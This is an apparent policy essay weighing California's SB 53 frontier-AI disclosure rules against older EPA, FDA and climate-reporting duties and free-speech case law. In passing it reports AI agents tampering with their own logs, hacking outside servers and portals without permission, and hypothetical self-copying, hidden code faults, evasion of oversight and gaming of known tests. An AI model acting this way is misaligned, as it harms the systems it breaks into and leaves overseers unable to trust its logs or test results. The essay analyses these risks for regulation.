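An internal-use summary, like a chemical plant's worst-case scenario, is about an accident that has not happened, and the government restricts who can read it. According to the committee's analysis, the internal-use assessments became confidential only through late amendments. Congress also restricted the chemical scenarios after the fact, because it feared terrorism.

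EPA's worst-case analysis and SB 53's catastrophic risk assessment have much less in common as calculations. Two water treatment plants with the same chlorine cylinder outdoors and similar surroundings will report about the same distance for a worst-case release. Two developers with identical models could reach opposite conclusions because one might examine whether the model could copy itself to an outside server, and the other whether it could hide faults in the code it writes for the company. They might also disagree about how likely either event is. EPA does not require plants to estimate likelihood, but a catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to be "foreseeable and material", so a developer has to consider it.

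The rules differ most clearly in how they treat safeguards. EPA does not let a plant assume that an emergency shutoff valve will work, but SB 53 lets a developer assume that its monitoring will catch a misbehaving model, even though OpenAI's agents tampered with their own logs.

SB 53 also requires only a summary of "any assessment" the developer has made, and sets no minimum number. A developer must follow its framework's rules on assessing internal use, but it writes the framework itself. EPA, by contrast, sets the minimum frequency at which a chemical company must model its largest tank. EPA also uses the result to help decide how strictly to regulate the plant, whereas a worrying summary has no automatic consequence in California.

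The older duty that most resembles SB 53's may be the open-ended worst-case analysis that federal agencies had to prepare until 1986. SB 53 avoids the endless speculation that led to the end of that requirement, but only because it lets each developer decide when it has considered enough scenarios.

The internal-use summaries would be more vulnerable in court than chemical scenarios because they contain more opinion, but they would have a better chance than the confidential reports in *NetChoice*. The judges objected to those reports because businesses had to say which content might harm children. The summaries mostly cover what a model might do inside the company, such as evading oversight or sabotaging research, and a company can judge sabotage to be harmful without taking a political position.

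### Frameworks, risk assessments and climate-risk reports

SB 53's published documents closely resemble California's climate-risk reports. Both laws require a company to publish its own account of how it might contribute to or suffer serious future harm and what it is doing about the risk, and both let the company choose its assumptions. A developer could therefore argue that the chance of its next model helping someone make a biological weapon is just as speculative as the predictions that the Ninth Circuit would not let California require.

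California would have three good answers. The first is that much of a safety framework describes what a company does, such as how it protects its weights or who reviews a release. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that in *X Corp.* the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing content moderation policies. The statement "We test every model for hacking ability before release" is a disclosure of that kind.

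Second, a transparency report accompanies a particular product, and customers can read it before they buy. The climate-risk report covered a company's whole business, whether or not it was selling anything in California. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to tie disclosures to products where they can, because courts are more likely to treat such disclosures as commercial speech.

Third, SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions about risk. A developer may write that its model poses almost no catastrophic risk if it believes this in good faith and has reasonable grounds.

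The third answer is weaker than it looks, because the court blocked the climate-risk reporting requirement even though a company could also have reported that climate change posed little risk to its finances. The first answer has a similar problem, because the court also blocked the part of the law about measures a company had already adopted.

The product facts in a transparency report, such as release dates and supported languages, are fairly safe from legal challenge. Test results and descriptions of current practice should also survive if a court is willing to consider them separately. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, which tell the public the most, are the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to challenge.

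### No agreed way to calculate the risk

The legislature wrote in SB 53 that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act set no standard for calculating risk. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which defends the act, acknowledges that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behavior. After Reuters revealed an episode that OpenAI called the "wiki incident", the company said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behavior in training, testing and use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

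The best reply is that test results are facts, even if the risk is a matter of judgment. Suppose a developer turns off a model's safety filters and gives it 20 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and the model completes 12. That result is as factual as the pounds of solvent a factory reports, and the developer can report it without taking a view on whether the model is dangerous.

But the number depends heavily on how the developer ran the test. The same model might complete only seven tasks with one attempt at each, or 16 with better tools. A factory's estimates also vary with the method, as Boeing's chromium figures did, but they are at least measured in pounds, while hacking ability has no agreed unit. A developer that chooses its own tests can give a misleading impression even if every number it reports is true.

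### Disagreement among experts

Some experts think advanced AI could kill enormous numbers of people, while others think this is fanciful. Mission Local recalls that in 2024 eight members of Congress called the dangers behind California's first AI safety bill "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. A developer could cite the glyphosate case, in which scientific disagreement was enough to make a cancer warning controversial.

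However, that warning gave customers a message about the danger, while SB 53 lets the developer draw its own conclusion. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can also agree about what a model did in a test, or that it broke into another company's servers.

Ziosi and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented concerns, citing models that found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. This evidence makes reports about hacking easier to defend than they were in 2024. It gives less support to reports about loss of control that kills dozens of people, because a breach of a statistics portal is weak evidence about that risk. Expert disagreement is therefore a serious objection to requiring forecasts but a weak one to requiring incident reports.

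### No license to lose

A frontier developer needs no license comparable to a drug approval. When California's Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena about model security, companies were just starting to adopt a federal safety framework. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes that framework as self-regulatory. California therefore cannot defend the reports it requires as a condition of permission to sell, as the FDA could.

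AI developers' lack of a license matters less than it seems, because factories and ordinary employers have no license to lose either. It is more useful to ask whether the state could restrict the underlying activity. The state can forbid a company's software to break into a government portal, just as it can forbid a factory to poison a river, so a duty to report the break-in looks like an ordinary part of regulating that conduct.

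### Products made of words

The argument about the underlying activity is harder to make when a model produces text. Most of California's definition of catastrophic risk concerns a model's actions, but one part covers information that gives people expert-level help with a weapon.

A developer could argue that reporting on this last risk is like the reports on risks to children in *NetChoice*. The developer has to decide which answers are harmful, describe how it will prevent them, and then do what it described. The judges in *NetChoice* thought that a similar combination of duties turned businesses into censors for the state. The developer might also argue that a model's answers are protected speech, which courts have not settled.

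California can reply that it left out information already available elsewhere, and that it is concerned with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people, not with ideas that might upset someone. A recipe for nerve gas is an unpromising thing to defend as a contribution to debate. Still, the reply works only while the list of risks stays this narrow. If a later law required developers to report the risk that their models spread misinformation, it would look very much like the law in *X Corp.*

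The Medicare breach falls on the safer side of this line. Agents do almost everything by writing text, including breaking into computers, but Services Australia complained about an intrusion, not about anything the agent had said.

### What a better-drafted law would cost

The older duties suggest four changes to laws like SB 53. Each would make the law easier to defend in court but would also have a drawback.

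The first option is to require facts instead of judgements, which is also the main advice of Sokhansanj and Arnold. A state could replace the summary of a developer's risk assessment with a list of the tests it ran, the conditions and the scores. But the developer usually understands its model better than anyone else, and the regulator would lose the developer's opinion of the risk. A table of scores could also mislead readers as badly as a table of pounds of chemicals. And some of what SB 53 achieves depends on companies making commitments, which a list of facts would not contain. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI, reported by Forlini, rests on such a commitment, and the group would have had no basis for it if the law covered only test scores.

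A compromise would be to require both facts and opinions, but in separate sections of the statute that can each stand alone. The factual requirements could then survive if a court struck down the opinion requirements, unlike in *X Corp.* This takes almost no extra work, and it is surprising that legislatures do not do it more often.

The second change is to standardize the test method. A state agency could specify the tasks, the number of attempts and the safeguards a developer must switch off, much as EPA specified the wind speed for worst-case scenarios. Developers would then report results from the government's method, and the public could compare those results.

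Fixed measures go out of date, though, and they do so faster for AI than for a chemical such as chlorine. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations is already an example. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that developers can now get more capability from a model after training, for example by letting it reason for longer or make repeated attempts. An ability that once took 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24, or 1 percent of the act's threshold, if the developer uses more computing power when running the model. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for deciding which models to look at first, but not sufficient on their own.

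California expected some of this and required its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only recommend changes, and the list leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack. An agency that can write the rules itself could move faster. NHTSA has already amended its crash-reporting order three times, and New York's regulator will be able to write detailed rules under the RAISE Act.

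Companies can also tailor their behavior to a fixed test. Under EPA's method, a plant can report a smaller worst case by replacing one large tank with many small ones. A developer that knew the 20 hacking tasks in advance could train its model to fail or refuse them without making it any safer. Keeping the tasks secret would help, but then outsiders could not check whether they were any good.

Under the third change, a developer would send the state a form and the state would put it online, so the company would not have to address the public itself. *Riley* gives this arrangement some support. Having the state publish need not weaken public pressure, since EPA has always published the toxic release figures for each plant.

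California keeps its incident reports confidential. This protects security details but gives up the public pressure that the toxic release program relied on, because journalists and customers cannot shame a company that is not named. OpenAI's conduct over the past year suggests that naming the company matters. It discussed the wiki incident publicly only after Reuters reported it, and apologized to Australia only after Albanese complained. Neither response proves that its models became safer, but an anonymized report to the legislature would probably have prompted less of a response.

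An agency can also stop publishing information, as EPA did when it took its chemical accident tool offline and left its cancer estimates out of an update. A framework on a developer's own website does not depend on election results.

The fourth change is a no-admission clause. Developers have had a more pressing reason to want one since November 2026, when California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass on incident reports, and nothing in the act suggests that they can't be used in an enforcement case. Developers will certainly consider this when deciding whether a borderline event is reportable.

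A clause copied from the drug rule would not fit SB 53 as it stands. The clause would let a developer file a report without conceding causation, but SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it caused an injury. The legislature would first have to change the trigger, for instance to any injury associated with a loss of control.

Even then, the benefit would be smaller than it is for drugs. FDA can accept millions of reports without admissions of responsibility because it looks for patterns among them. California may receive only a handful of AI incident reports a year. If companies describe what happened but always deny that their models were responsible, the state will have to investigate every case itself, without any new inspection powers. People harmed by a model might also find the report less useful in a lawsuit, depending on how judges read the clause.

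Of the four, separating facts from judgements and rewriting the incident trigger seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. Fixing the method would help most in court but is the hardest to do well, and a bad test could be worse than none if people trusted the result.

### Is disclosure the wrong tool?

Some critics think disclosure laws are the wrong kind of law for frontier AI. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53 requires developers to say what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The act does not define an adequate risk assessment, require particular tests or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails its own evaluation. The essay says such a law "would not have prevented Chernobyl", just as financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not ended obesity.

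Those comparisons set a very high standard, because a rule can do some good without solving the problem, as mandatory emissions reporting seems to have done. But a small improvement is worth more for pollution, where every ton avoided reduces the harm, than for a disaster that must not happen even once.

The older duties also support the critics because they were hardly ever the only control on a hazard. The more dangerous chemical plants must have a prevention program as well as a worst-case scenario. FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and OSHA can fine an employer for an unguarded machine whether or not anyone has been hurt. SB 53 has no equivalent, so the record of the older duties provides little evidence about whether reporting alone can control a dangerous technology.

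Critics also doubt that anyone can tell whether the reports are true. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The vetoed bill would have required yearly outside audits. Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face hack only because OpenAI gave them access. According to Mission Local, they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. State Senator Scott Wiener believes the vetoed bill would have covered the hack. Nobody can test that claim, but under a compulsory audit the company at least could not have chosen which days were examined.

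A law that holds developers to their own promises may also encourage them to promise less. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if certain dangers approached. The assessment does not show that SB 53 caused these changes, and commercial competition is an obvious alternative explanation. The incentive still exists, though, and none of the older duties has quite the same problem, because a factory cannot redefine a unit of measurement such as the pound.

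Defenders reply that California needed a first step. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may lock in methods that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed to harm. Reports give lawmakers evidence to act on. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues similarly for beginning with structured transparency, and the Reason Foundation thinks a narrow law suits a field without agreed standards.

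This is a good argument for a law that collects the right evidence. So far, the most informative evidence about AI agents has come from companies' voluntary statements, journalists, outside researchers and documents released to the Australian parliament. SB 53 did not require incident reports for the best-known hacks. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

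The critics' preferred remedy, a rule that a developer must pass an independent test before releasing a model, might be easier to defend against a compelled speech claim because it regulates what the company does and doesn't require it to write predictions. It would also burden developers far more than any report. The recommendations that Governor Newsom received in November include baseline standards and independent testing. To defeat those measures on free speech grounds, a developer would probably have to argue that releasing a model is itself protected speech, which is a much bigger claim than a right not to file a report.
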